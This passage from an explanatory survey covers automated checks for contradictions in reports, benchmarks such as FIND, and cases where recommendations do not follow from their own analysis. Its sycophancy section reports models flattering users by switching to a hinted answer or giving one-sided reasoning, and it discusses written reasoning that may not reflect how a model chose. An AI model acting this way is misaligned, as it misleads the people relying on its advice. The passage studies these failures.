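The range for the payback period allows for rounding to the nearest month. The first two constraints and the formula give a payback period of 20, which is outside the range, so the solver reports that the constraints are unsatisfiable. Many solvers can also return a small set of constraints that conflict. Here that set contains all four, since removing any one would let the other three all be true.

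A solver catches joint inconsistencies by checking all the constraints at once, so nobody has to decide in advance which three claims to compare. The same method would work for the report on Chinese households, with one variable for each stratum's share and a constraint that the shares add up to 100%. It also works for logical claims such as "applies to every office" and "does not apply in Germany".

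The conflict also includes the formula, which may be wrong. If the clinic had received a rebate, the correct formula would subtract it from the cost. The solver shows only that the report's figures don't fit the formula in the translation.

Errors in the translation are therefore the main weakness. If the translation labels the same cost "cost" in one constraint and "price" in another, the solver will treat them as separate quantities and miss any conflict between the constraints. Conversely, if it uses one variable for both a company's German and worldwide staff numbers, the solver will raise a false alarm because two true statements will look contradictory.

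The translation must also include facts that readers take for granted. A person immediately sees the conflict in Gokul and colleagues' three statements about the Smiths' skiing and tropical holidays, but a solver will find them consistent unless further rules state that the skiing takes place on holiday and that nobody skis in the tropics. Vague claims are also hard to translate. "Demand is growing strongly" has no obvious equation, so a translator would have to leave it out or invent a threshold.

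A "satisfiable" result therefore means only that the translated claims are compatible. An "unsatisfiable" result proves that the constraints conflict, which makes it stronger evidence than a model's label. Someone still has to check that the constraints match the report, which is easier if the program prints each constraint beside its source sentence. For the clinic, that means reading three sentences, one formula and their translations.

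## How well do automated checks work?

Automated checks find planted errors much more often than natural ones. In the study behind the FIND benchmark, GPT-5 with the single-prompt method found 64% of the inconsistencies that financial experts had planted in long documents. It found 7% of the inconsistencies that analysts had noticed in financial reports during their own work, usually in long tables.

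### The FIND benchmark

Lovering and colleagues collected 500 documents, using 125 for development and 375 for testing. The median test document is 35,000 tokens long, or roughly 26,000 words, and a quarter are longer than 78,000 tokens. Each test document contains one planted inconsistency, which took an average of two hours to create, label and review.

The model is prompted to list every inconsistency, with exact quotations and a short description of each conflict. Asking for only one would be unfair, because a model could name a real error that the document's authors had missed and still fail the test. The main score, which is similar to recall, is the share of documents for which the planted inconsistency appears anywhere on the model's list.

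GPT-4.1 decides whether an item on the list matches the planted inconsistency. Its verdicts agreed almost perfectly with people's on a sample of 200 responses (kappa = 0.96). This is reassuring because LLM judges can be much too generous. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) gave judges outlines based on unmodified scientific papers and asked whether each outline had caught a contradiction that was added to the papers only later. The correct answer was always no, but o3 answered yes 30% of the time and o4-mini 50%. In one example, the outline discussed the same parameter as the contradiction but didn't point out the conflict.

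Kensho, the company where Lovering and colleagues work, published scores for two newer models in the article *Can LLMs be trusted to automatically detect inconsistencies within documents?* GPT-5.4 mini found 67% of the planted inconsistencies and GPT-5.5 found 76%. There appear to be no published FIND scores for later models.

| Documents (75 of each) | Average length in tokens | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
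|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-market reports | 10,000 | 87% | 88% | 92% |
| Reports on forthcoming bond sales | 12,000 | 67% | 71% | 83% |
| Quarterly company filings | 63,000 | 73% | 61% | 84% |
| Local-government bond disclosures | 123,000 | 43% | 40% | 60% |
| Non-fiction books | 109,000 | 52% | 45% | 63% |
| All | 63,000 | 64% | 61% | 76% |

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the best of the 11 models in the original study, and the gap between them could be due to chance. The best open model, Gemma 3 27B, scored only 23%. This matters to organisations that have to run a model on their own computers because they can't send confidential documents to an outside company.

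GPT-5.5 missed 24% of the planted inconsistencies, compared with 36% for GPT-5. It improved most on the local-government disclosures, but still missed two in five of the inconsistencies there.

Scores were generally lower for longer documents. After allowing for the source and the type of inconsistency, Lovering and colleagues found that both leading models scored about 2.6 points lower for every extra 10,000 tokens, which would mean about 10 points lower on a document of 60,000 tokens than on one of 20,000. They call this a correlation and don't claim that length causes the misses. In the table, however, GPT-5 did better on company filings than on the much shorter reports on bond sales.

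The experts planted most of the inconsistencies in the first half of the documents, so the scores are weaker evidence about errors near the end, such as a conclusion that conflicts with the earlier analysis.

Structural inconsistencies, such as a reference to the wrong table, were the hardest type:

| Type | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Numeric | 68% | 67% |
| Non-numeric | 70% | 65% |
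| Structural | 54% | 48% |

Part of this gap arises because many structural cases are in books, which are long. With source and length taken into account, GPT-5's gap was about 10 points, which could be due to chance. Structural cases may still be harder because some consist of missing information, and a model can't compare two passages if one isn't there.

These scores also depend on telling the model to look for inconsistencies. *ProReviewer* (2026) tested systems that write general reviews of scientific papers. Each of the 115 papers contained one planted error in a finding, result or conclusion, and a system got credit only if its review listed the error among the paper's weaknesses. The best system caught 27% of the errors. It overlooked some numerical inconsistencies, and it recorded some errors in its working log but left them out of the review. The planted errors differ from FIND's,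 so the percentages aren't directly comparable. Even so, someone looking for contradictions should ask for them specifically, because a general review may miss them.

### False alarms

Financial experts graded GPT-5's flags on 25 documents from each FIND source, resolving their many disagreements by discussion. GPT-5 raised an average of 2.6 flags per document, and on average 52.5% of its flags were correct. It took only about a minute and a half per document, so it is worth using if someone has time to check two or three flags for each one.

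Precision was highest, at 65.7%, on the local-government disclosures, where GPT-5's recall was lowest. A check can therefore miss most of the errors even when most of its flags are correct.

Every FIND document contains at least one inconsistency, which probably makes precision higher than it would be on documents with none. But GPT-5 also did well on 25 unaltered computational linguistics papers with no known inconsistencies. It raised 4.4 flags per paper, and 72.1% of them, or about three per paper, were real. The graders classed over 90% of the flags as real or otherwise helpful, but none of the inconsistencies changed a paper's conclusions.

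Precision can be far lower when real inconsistencies are rare. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) searched for natural inconsistencies in a model specification, a document that sets out how an AI model should behave. Two methods that gave a model access to the full specification produced 9 and 16 flags, and manual checking found no real inconsistencies among them. Another method had a model examine related groups of rules and report any inconsistencies directly. It produced 221 flags, of which 3 were real, a precision of 1.4%.

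These false alarms often occurred because a check found two passages that seemed to conflict but missed a nearby exception. For example, the specification lets the model transform content, such as by rewriting it, and also prohibits certain content. One method flagged these rules as inconsistent, although the passage on transformations explicitly covers cases where they overlap.

Models also invent contradictions through faulty reasoning. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) asked several models to assess research papers on microbes and cancer. Gemini 2.5 Pro invented or misread one contradiction, GPT-5 two and GPT-5 Nano four. Gemini's response stated that the figures for a subgroup didn't add up to the correct value, but its own addition showed that they did. If a model shows its calculation beside each flag, a reader can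 quickly dismiss such errors. Missed contradictions are harder to catch. One paper was inconsistent about which type of laboratory mouse its experiments used, and none of the models noticed.

### Errors that nobody planted

Lovering and colleagues tested the same 11 models on the 45 financial reports in which analysts had found errors. Claude Sonnet 4 did best, finding the known error in 5 of the 45 reports (11%), and GPT-5 found it in 3 (7%). With so few reports, the models' ranking means little. But even allowing for chance, the best model would probably find fewer than a quarter of such errors.

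The drop from 64% seems to come from the errors themselves, since neither length nor subject matter explains it. These reports averaged 48,000 tokens, compared with 63,000 for FIND, and GPT-5 found 73% of the planted inconsistencies in company filings, which cover similar material.

The analysts' errors usually involve many more figures than the planted ones. To find one, the model would often have to pick the right column in a long table, copy every entry correctly and add them up. A deterministic check is well suited to this kind of error, so it might find these errors even if the single-prompt method scores low.

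Planted errors tend to be small and local. *Diagnosing Fine-Grained Inconsistency Classification in Financial Disclosure Text* (2026) uses 5,940 passages of financial text with inserted inconsistencies, and the median edit is 72 characters, or about a dozen words. The surrounding text usually stays the same, so the statement that the edit contradicts may be only a sentence or two away. The person planting an error must also be able to show that it is one, which favours clear conflicts between a few passages. In FIND, the conflicting passages can be further apart, but its planted errors probably have some of the same bias.

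Unlike planted errors, the natural errors in a published report have also been through review. The report's writers and reviewers will have corrected many of the obvious mistakes, so those that remain are the ones people tend to miss.

Results for scientific papers fit this explanation. Lovering and colleagues found 25 computational linguistics papers whose authors had corrected an inconsistency in a later version, then gave GPT-5 the uncorrected versions. It found the known inconsistency in 12 of them, far more than in the financial reports. The authors had been able to find these errors themselves. GPT-5's training data may also have included the corrected versions, which would inflate its score.

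A newer model has done well at finding natural errors in equations and proofs. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) tested models on 26 retracted papers in mathematics and computer science, which contained 29 such errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro found more than half of them. The best result in the original study of that benchmark was 21.1%. Many faulty proofs don't contradict anything else in the paper, so this is only indirect evidence about detecting internal inconsistencies. The share of errors found also doesn't show how many false alarms a reader would have to check to find the real errors.

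GPT-5 found real inconsistencies in the financial reports despite its low score on them. When the experts graded its flags on 25 of those reports, it had raised about four per report, and half were real, or about 50 in total. Hardly any of these were on the analysts' list, and the reports probably contain other errors that neither the model nor the analysts found. A check like this is therefore more useful as an addition to human review than as a replacement for it.

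Different models can also find different errors. When Lovering and colleagues checked a draft of their own paper, GPT-5 found three real errors and Gemini 2.5 Pro found four, but only one error was on both lists. The researchers had planted an error in the draft, which Gemini found and GPT-5 missed. After several rounds of checks with more than one model, the researchers found another error themselves, a table with its columns in the wrong order. Combining two models' lists is an inexpensive way to improve recall, but it produces more flags to check.

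### Yes-or-no questions

Models were far worse at this task a few years ago. In 2024, *ContraDoc* (Li, Raheja and Kumar) tested models on 449 news articles, Wikipedia articles and stories, each containing a contradiction. A language model wrote the contradictions, and people filtered the results. The documents were short, at most about 2,200 tokens.

GPT-4 could often locate a contradiction that it wouldn't have reported without being told that one was there. When the researchers asked whether each document contradicted itself, GPT-4 answered yes for only 8% of the 449 contradictory documents, and GPT-3.5 for one. But when they told GPT-4 that there was a contradiction and asked for the five sentences most likely to contain it, GPT-4 included the right one 70.2% of the time, compared with 16% for random choices.

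Llama 2 70B made the opposite mistake when the researchers asked for a verdict with supporting sentences. It flagged 95% of the contradictory documents, but also about 98% of the consistent ones, so its high recall was almost useless for telling them apart. When it flagged a contradictory document, the sentences it quoted as evidence were correct only 14.5% of the time.

GPT-4 both recognized the contradiction and identified the sentences involved in 35.6% of the contradictory documents. Research on using language models to detect inconsistencies in documents was still limited in early 2026, according to *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs*.

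Li and colleagues found that contradictions were no harder to detect in longer documents or when the contradictory sentences were further apart. This doesn't necessarily conflict with FIND, where the documents are many times longer. A difference of 1,000 tokens may have little effect on detection even if a difference of 50,000 has a large one.

Their conference poster also contains a naturally occurring error. Its results table gives GPT-3.5 a precision of 57%, a recall of 62% and an F1 score of 41%, but F1 must lie between precision and recall. Other figures in the same row imply a precision of about 62% and a recall of 41%, so the numbers seem to have shifted by one column.

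More recent models can still give uninformative answers to yes-or-no questions. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) gave three open models the full text of articles from eight journals and asked whether each article contained "clear errors". Gemma 3 27B answered yes for almost every article, and GPT-OSS 120B did so for over 90% of the articles in six of the journals. The answers depended much more on the model than on the journal.

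Some of those answers may have been correct. If GPT-5 can find about three real inconsistencies in an ordinary linguistics paper, most published articles probably contain some kind of error. But a model that flags nearly every document doesn't help a reader decide which ones to check.

### Tests on AI-written reports

The documents in FIND came from professionals, and checks could do better or worse on deep research reports. They could do better because these reports are usually shorter. Zhao and colleagues, for example, trained a judge whose input limit of 40,960 tokens has to hold the user's question, the grading instructions and two whole reports. If nobody has edited a report, its obvious errors will also still be there. But many of its errors may be changes in scope or definition, as in the report on China's nine social strata, and FIND contains relatively few non-numeric cases. A fair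 test would need AI-written reports in which experts had already found as many inconsistencies as they could.

Zhao and colleagues did test LLM judges on AI-written reports, but on a different task. Each judge considered eight aspects of two reports on the same question, including internal consistency, and chose the one with the better logic overall. The researchers compared each judge's choices with the majority verdicts of three experts on 1,572 pairs of reports. The questions came from existing deep research benchmarks and the question-and-answer websites Zhihu (in Chinese) and Quora (in English).

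LLM judges often favour a text because of its position, so each judge compared every pair of reports in both orders. Its answer counted as correct only if it matched the experts' choice both times. A judge that guessed at random would be correct about 25% of the time.

| Judge | Deep research benchmarks (102 pairs) | Zhihu (1,170 pairs) | Quora (300 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LogicJudge | 74.5% | 75.0% | 73.0% |
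| Qwen3-Max | 73.5% | 71.7% | 69.7% |
| Majority vote of o3, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.7% | 73.6% | 71.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.6% | 74.0% | 70.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, thinking mode | 65.7% | 41.9% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5 | 62.8% | 71.6% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 61.8% | 65.0% | 66.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54.9% | 68.2% | 62.3% |

Zhao and colleagues trained their own judge, LogicJudge, on pairs of reports that o3, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had compared. They kept only the pairs on which all three models agreed and gave the same verdict when the order was reversed, about 29,700 in total. LogicJudge agreed with the experts more often than the other judges did on all three sets of questions, but its lead was small. On the deep research benchmarks, it beat Qwen3-Max by one pair out of 102.

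Newer models weren't always better judges. GPT-5.1 agreed with the experts less often than GPT-5 did, and Gemini 3 Pro less often than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Longer reasoning didn't reliably help either. Gemini 2.5 Pro's agreement on the Zhihu questions fell from 74.0% to 41.9% in thinking mode. Anyone who relies on an LLM judge should therefore retest it after changing the model or its settings.

LogicJudge's 73–75% measures how often it agrees with human experts about which of two reports is better, not what share of contradictions it finds. A judge can pick the better report without noticing a contradiction in either, and the experts agreed with each other least on consistency. Perfect agreement isn't a realistic target either. In a sample of 200 pairs, two experts with the same detailed instructions gave the same overall verdict 81.7% of the time.

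### Padding and missing links

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether judges could be misled. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro write altered versions of 300 reports. Two annotators screened the altered versions, and each judge compared them with the originals.

In one set of tests, the altered version presented the same content differently. It might repeat points in other words, add headings and numbering, or label existing statements as "evidence". A judge failed if it chose the altered version.

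Repeating points in other words misled judges most consistently. The headings and "evidence" labels also misled them to some extent, while adding cautious phrases had the least effect. LogicJudge was resistant to most of these changes but more susceptible to added length. When a judge is used to choose between drafts, a padded draft may therefore win even though it contains every contradiction in the shorter one.

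In the other set, the altered version had a real defect in one of the eight aspects, such as a contradiction or a missing step in an argument. A judge failed if it chose the altered version on that aspect or called a tie. DeepSeek-V3 failed often on nearly every aspect, while GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Qwen3-Max failed much less often.

The reasoning model o3 had particular trouble detecting missing steps in an argument and poor connections between neighbouring passages. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it fills in the missing link and then treats the report as if the link were there. They didn't test this explanation separately, but it fits another of their results. When o3 penalised a defect, it usually lowered its verdict only on the aspect with the defect, so it doesn't seem to have confused the aspects with one another.

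The same habit could hide a contradiction. Given the clinic report, a model might assume a $180,000 rebate that the report never mentions and conclude that a payback period of 14 months is correct. The methods that searched the model specification made the opposite mistake and missed an explanation that was in the text. Instructing the model to look for a sentence that resolves each apparent conflict, and to quote it exactly, guards against both errors. If the model can't find one, the conflict should stay on the list.

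## When does a recommendation fail to follow from its own analysis?

A report can pass every check for contradictions and still make a recommendation that its analysis doesn't support. The analysis may favour a different option, which is a reasoning-conclusion mismatch. It may list points for and against without a rule for weighing them, so the same points could have led to a different recommendation. Or it may support the recommendation only under conditions that the recommendation doesn't state.

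### The analysis favours another option

Suppose a report scores two suppliers out of 10 on cost, quality and speed, where a higher cost score means a lower price. It multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results:

| Criterion | Weight | Supplier A | Supplier B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 0.5 | 6 | 8 |
| Quality | 0.3 | 9 | 7 |
| Speed | 0.2 | 7 | 6 |
| Weighted total | | 7.1 | 7.3 |

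The total for A is (0.5 × 6) + (0.3 × 9) + (0.2 × 7) = 7.1, and the total for B is (0.5 × 8) + (0.3 × 7) + (0.2 × 6) = 7.3. B scores higher, yet the report recommends A.

Recommending supplier A despite its lower total is an internal inconsistency only if the report also includes the rule that the supplier with the highest total is the best choice. In that case, the scores, weights, rule and recommendation can't all be right. Without the rule, A could still be the better choice for a reason the table doesn't cover, and a check for contradictions alone would find nothing.

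The mismatch has at least three possible explanations. The writer may have used a criterion that isn't in the table, such as the cost of ending an existing contract with A. The report may contain an error. For example, an earlier draft may have used weights of 0.4 for cost, 0.4 for quality and 0.2 for speed, under which A wins by 7.4 to 7.2, and nobody updated the recommendation when the weights changed. Or the table may not have influenced the choice. A model may have been biased towards A from the start, perhaps because the user seemed to favour it, and added a scoring table because reports of this kind usually have one.

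The ranking is also fragile. If the weight for speed stays at 0.2, moving 0.05 from cost to quality gives them weights of 0.45 and 0.35, which erases B's lead and leaves the suppliers tied at 7.25. The weights in a report can rarely be justified that precisely.

*CLExEval* (Ajmal M., Roy and colleagues, 2026) measured something close to this mismatch in medical diagnosis. It gave two models 40 rare cases, each in five versions. The fullest version names the diagnosis, and the others leave out progressively more clues. Each model wrote a "Thinking" section and then a final response. Whenever the final diagnosis was wrong, a program checked whether the correct one appeared in the "Thinking" section.

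| Model | Wrong diagnoses in 200 attempts | Correct diagnosis in the reasoning | Share of wrong diagnoses | Share of all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86 | 59 | 68.6% | 29.5% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B (a medical model) | 100 | 44 | 44.0% | 22.0% |

These figures probably overstate how often the reasoning favoured the correct diagnosis. The prompt asked for three to five possible diagnoses, followed by reasons for eliminating the unlikely ones. A model that lists the right disease and then rejects it has made a medical error, but its conclusion follows from its reasoning. The program counts this error the same way as when a model argues for one disease and then names another. It also counts the two cases in which GPT-4o-mini failed on the fullest version, where it could have copied the correct diagnosis from the prompt.

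LLM judges can overlook a wrong conclusion if the reasoning before it looks good. In one case, a baby had a blockage at the outlet of the stomach. HuatuoGPT's reasoning included signs of this, but its final response placed the blockage in the first part of the small intestine. LLM judges gave the diagnosis full marks even though they were given the correct answer, while human experts gave it zero. In a test set, GPT-4o-mini approved 15.5% of the wrong diagnoses and Llama 3.1 8B approved 81.0%.

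*Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides clearer examples because it classifies the content of the reasoning. The paper studies sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with the opinion of a user or an authority. Six models answered about 6,000 multiple-choice questions, half with a correct answer and half that called for judgement. The models answered each question once without a hint, and again when the user favoured one option or claimed that a Stanford professor did. An answer was sycophantic if the model switched from its original choice to the hinted option.

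Three doctoral students read 200 pieces of reasoning that ended in a sycophantic answer and described what had gone wrong. GPT-4o turned their descriptions into categories and labelled the remaining cases. On questions with a correct answer, the most common category was "inconsistency", in which the reasoning supports another answer or none, but the conclusion switches to the hinted option.

The same failure occurs on questions of judgement. In one example, a teacher who has often criticised a style of music accidentally reveals that they like one of its songs. The user asks whether the teacher should admit that the criticism wasn't entirely truthful, and suggests that the answer is no. The model, Qwen 2.5 7B, mentions the risk to the teacher's credibility, but also describes the benefits of honesty and proposes a tactful way to admit the truth. It then concludes that the teacher shouldn't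 admit it.

The categories probably miss some mismatches. In an algebra problem where the user suggested 12.5, Qwen calculated 2, which wasn't one of the options, and then answered 12.5. Feng and colleagues use this as an example of a calculation error. Annotators were told to label only the first mistake, so a wrong calculation could hide a later mismatch.

On questions of judgement, the most common failure was one-sided reasoning, which gave only the advantages of the hinted option or the disadvantages of the other. This may be the greater danger for reports, because most recommendations call for judgement. If the clinic's director told a deep research system that she liked the scheduling software, the system might leave out the drawbacks. The analysis would then match the recommendation, and a reader who compared the two would find no inconsistency.

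### No rule connects the analysis to the recommendation

The answer about the Princeton PhD place has a different fault. It lists risks and then benefits without connecting them. Zhao and colleagues note that phrases such as "therefore, in the long run" only make the text flow. They class the fault as weak coherence between neighbouring passages, not internal inconsistency. That seems right, since a PhD can both cost someone income and improve their career.

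The answer lacks a decision rule, meaning a statement of what would make one option better than the other. Suppose the user would earn $50,000 a year less for five years, a total of $250,000. They would recover that money in 10 years if the degree later raised their salary by $25,000 a year, but would need 25 years if it raised their salary by only $10,000. The list of risks and benefits is the same in both cases, but many people would accept the place in the first and decline it in the second.

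A reader can test for a missing rule by reversing the recommendation and asking which sentences in the analysis would have to change. If none would, the analysis doesn't favour either option. For example, an analysis that lists the drawbacks of a PhD and then its benefits could precede advice to resign or to stay.

Models can also identify a serious flaw and then fail to give it enough weight. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 1,858 pairs of machine learning experiment designs. One design in each pair comes from a published paper, and the other is a copy with a flaw added, usually by changing about 2% of the text. A model sees each pair in both orders and has to choose the sounder design each time. Claude Opus 5 chose correctly both times for 77.9% of the pairs and Claude Opus 4.6 for 43%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers had removed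 many of the easy pairs, so these scores would be higher on an ordinary sample.

When models chose the flawed design, their reasoning often mentioned the flaw. Some models dismissed it as standard practice or treated a detailed description as a sign of rigour. Others criticised both designs without working out which problem mattered most. Ebadian and colleagues don't report how often each of these happened, but they examined 8,781 cases where a model chose correctly with the designs in one order and chose the flawed design when the order was reversed. They had Claude Opus 4.7 compare the model's reasoning for the correct choice with a description of the added flaw. In 85.5% of cases, that reasoning identified the flaw exactly.

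In one example, a design left failures out of a win rate. The model called this a red flag when it saw the designs in one order and a perfect solution when it saw them in the other. Its answers were inconsistent between runs, and a reader with only one of them might see a confident argument for the worse design.

On 896 of the harder pairs, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better when the prompt mentioned that one design contained a flaw, and better still when it named the type of flaw. Reviews that sorted each design's problems by severity also helped, even though they didn't reveal that anyone had added a flaw. This fits the idea that the models could recognise the problems but didn't give the decisive ones enough weight.

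Some of the apparent errors may be reasonable disagreements. Reviewers with graduate training in machine learning examined 210 pairs, including 79 that three strong models had all got wrong, and found a real and consequential flaw in only 66% of those 79. When reviewers rejected a pair, they usually agreed that the edit changed the method but not that it made the experiment clearly worse. Agreeing that a weakness exists is often easier than agreeing on how much it should count, so a report needs to state its decision rule.

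### The recommendation is stronger than the caveats allow

Suppose the clinic report had put the cost at $420,000 and the savings at $30,000 a month. Its payback period of 14 months would be correct and within the managers' limit of 18 months. But suppose that, according to Section 5, the savings could be a quarter lower if staff were slow to adopt the software. At $22,500 a month, the payback period would be almost 19 months. The recommendation that the clinic should buy the software would therefore be too strong. The analysis would support buying it only if the managers could expect savings of at least about $23,300 a month (420,000 / 18).

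Zhao and colleagues' criteria for judging such conclusions come from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. In his model, an argument has a claim, grounds (the evidence for the claim) and a warrant (the reason the evidence supports the claim). It may also have qualifiers, which limit how strongly the claim holds, and rebuttals, which describe when it would fail. In the clinic example, the recommendation omits a qualifier that the analysis contains.

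A missing warrant can also make a conclusion too strong. Zhao and colleagues describe a market report on laboratory devices that break open cells. The report attributes rising demand to the growth of the biomedical industry and to government policy, but it doesn't identify which kinds of laboratory work need more of these devices, or any policy that would help laboratories buy them, such as research grants for equipment. Its evidence may show that the industry and the market grew at the same time, but that doesn't establish that one caused the other.

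Feng and colleagues have a category close to this failure, "trivializing costs", for reasoning that mentions a drawback and then dismisses it as minor or manageable without giving a reason. In their example, a couple are considering surrogacy but worry about exploiting another woman. Qwen's reasoning concludes that surrogacy is viable if the couple can resolve their ethical concerns, but its final answer is to pursue surrogacy, without that condition. The couple were asking because they hadn't resolved those concerns. This is partly because the prompt offered only two options, neither of them conditional. A report can include the condition in its recommendation.

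The paper by Feng and colleagues also overstates its findings. Its introduction says step-by-step reasoning reduces sycophancy "across all settings", but its results include a clear exception. The table shows how often two models switched from a correct answer to the hinted one when the hint came from the supposed professor.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.9% | 20.7% |
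| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.0% | 25.1% |

The introduction could be right if it refers to an average over all six models, but the results section's "in most cases" is more accurate. There appear to be no published figures on how often deep research reports overstate their recommendations in this way.

### Does the written reasoning show how the model chose?

A written analysis may leave out something that influenced the model's choice, or the model may have written it to justify a choice it had already made. Feng and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which models' explanations differed from the process that produced their answers. This possibility makes the supplier report harder to interpret. If its analysis were a faithful record of how the model chose, the model would have worked out that B was better and then made a mistake in the last step, so the correction would be to recommend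 B.

Their own experiments on three open models give mixed evidence. They used a method called Tuned Lens, which estimates from a model's internal state which answer it currently favours. They divided each piece of reasoning into ten parts and, after each part, measured which way the model leaned:

lean = score for the original answer − score for the hinted answer

The model calculates the probability of each answer from the scores. A positive result means the model favours the answer it gave without the hint.

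When a model ended up following the hint, its lean moved further towards the hinted answer as the reasoning went on, even in some cases where it had favoured its original answer at the start. When the reasoning led a model to reject the hint, the lean moved the other way. This suggests that the written reasoning helped to determine the answer, since the lean would have stayed about the same if the answer had been fixed before the writing began. The evidence isn't conclusive, because later parts of the reasoning are more likely to name the favoured option, and that alone could shift the measurement.

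But the text seldom revealed these shifts. For the cases where reasoning overcame the hint, GPT-4o checked whether the text contained open disagreement with the hint, or gave the hinted option more attention than the same model's text did without a hint. Usually the text did neither, so a reader couldn't have known that the model had ever favoured the hinted answer. All three models date from 2024 and are fairly small, so current models may behave differently.

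Written reasoning can also look like a decision process because the prompt asked for that style. In CLExEval, GPT-4o-mini received instructions to think aloud as if teaching a junior doctor, with suggested phrases such as "At first, I wondered if...". HuatuoGPT received no such instructions. Ajmal M. and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o-mini often considers the right diagnosis without committing to it, but some of its apparent hesitation may have come from the prompt. The difference in instructions could also explain part of the gap between the two models.

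The analysis in a deep research report is even further removed from the choice, because it is finished prose and different steps may produce different sections. A component that receives only summaries of the earlier sections, as in TVIR-Agent, could recommend A without ever receiving the scoring table.

A mismatch therefore shows that the written analysis doesn't justify the recommendation, but not how the model reached that recommendation or which supplier is better. Agreement can also be hard to interpret, since a model can write a matching justification after making its choice. Changing the recommendation to B would make the supplier report consistent. But if the model had invented the scores after choosing A, the case for B would be no stronger than the case for A.

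## What do contradictions, or their absence, show about a recommendation's reliability?

A contradiction proves that at least one of the conflicting statements is false, but not which one. Anyone acting on the report therefore needs to know whether correcting the error could reverse the recommendation, and how far to trust the statements that don't conflict with anything.

Someone acting on a report therefore needs to know whether correcting the error could reverse the recommendation, and how far to trust the statements that don't conflict with anything.

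### Testing whether a decisive claim is involved

A reader can test whether a contradiction involves a decisive claim by finding the point at which the recommendation would change, then correcting each conflicting figure in turn to see which side of that point the result falls on.

The clinic's managers will buy the scheduling software only if it pays for itself within 18 months. It costs $600,000, so it must save more than $33,333 a month (600,000 / 18). The recommendation to buy holds if the 14-month payback is correct, since that implies savings of about $42,900 a month, but not if the stated savings of $30,000 a month are correct.

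| Figure that is wrong, if the other two are right | Corrected figure | Payback period | Should the clinic buy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payback period | 20 months | 20 months | No |
| Savings | About $42,900 a month | 14 months | Yes |
| Cost | $420,000 | 14 months | Yes |

Two of the three corrections preserve the recommendation, but that doesn't give it a two-in-three chance of being right, because the corrections aren't equally likely. The payback period is calculated from the other two figures, so the most likely explanation may be a division error or an outdated summary.

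More than one figure may also be wrong, as was often the case when ChatGPT contradicted itself in Mündler and colleagues' experiment. If the clinic would really save $35,000 a month, the payback period would be about 17 months, so the recommendation would stand even though the printed savings and payback period were both wrong. The threshold is therefore more useful than the list of corrections. If the managers trust the cost, they only have to find out whether the savings exceed $33,333 a month, which may be easier than finding the exact amount.

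Whether a contradiction affects the choice depends on the decision as well as the error. Managers willing to wait 24 months would buy the software under all three corrections, so the same contradiction wouldn't affect their choice. But in the scoring table for suppliers A and B, a one-point conflict over A's quality score would determine which supplier comes out ahead, because that point is worth 0.3 in the total and B leads by only 0.2.

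### What a contradiction suggests about the rest of the report

A contradiction that isn't decisive can still be evidence of careless work. If a system gave two founding dates for the software company and never compared them, it may not have compared the costs either. Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability given new evidence, shows how much the contradiction should change our confidence in the recommendation.

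Call a report unsound if its recommendation depends on a serious error, whether or not the error produces a contradiction. Suppose that 20% of reports are unsound, and that contradictions appear in 60% of unsound reports and 15% of sound ones. These rates are invented. In 1,000 reports, they would give the following numbers:

| | With a contradiction | Without one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsound | 120 | 80 | 200 |
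| Sound | 120 | 680 | 800 |
| Total | 240 | 760 | 1,000 |

Half of the 240 reports with a contradiction are unsound, so finding one raises the chance of unsoundness from 20% to 50%. As a formula:

P(unsound, given a contradiction) = (0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.15) = 0.5

Of the 760 reports without a contradiction, 80 are unsound. Finding no contradiction therefore lowers the chance that a report is unsound to about 10.5%, roughly half the starting figure.

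How much a contradiction changes the estimate depends on how much more common contradictions are in unsound reports than in sound ones. In this example, they are four times as common. If almost every report contained a contradiction, finding one would mean little. This may be closer to the case for deep research reports, since the judge that Ma and colleagues used counted between one and five contradictions in an average report. With invented rates of 95% for unsound reports and 85% for sound ones, finding a contradiction would raise the chance that a report is unsound only from 20% to about 22%. The number and seriousness of contradictions would then be better evidence than the presence of one.

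The calculation also assumes that the reader finds every contradiction and raises no false alarms. The next table keeps the original invented rates and changes only how accurately the reader checks.

| Check | Chance of unsoundness after a flag | Chance after no flag |
|---|---|---|
| Flags every report with a contradiction and no others | 50% | 10.5% |
| Flags half of the reports with a contradiction and no others | 50% | 15.9% |
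| Flags 7% of the reports with a contradiction and no others | 50% | 19.5% |
| Flags half of the reports with a contradiction and 20% of the rest | 27.9% | 17.0% |

The 7% in the third row is the share of reports in which GPT-5 found the error that financial analysts had noticed. If a check is that weak, a clean result barely lowers the chance that the recommendation is unsound. The last row shows how much false alarms weaken unverified flags as evidence. A flag regains its full weight once a person confirms it.

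Experts would have to judge the recommendations in a large sample of reports to replace the invented rates with real ones, and there appear to be no such published figures. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers asked models several related questions and compared the answers.

### Consistency checks without an answer key

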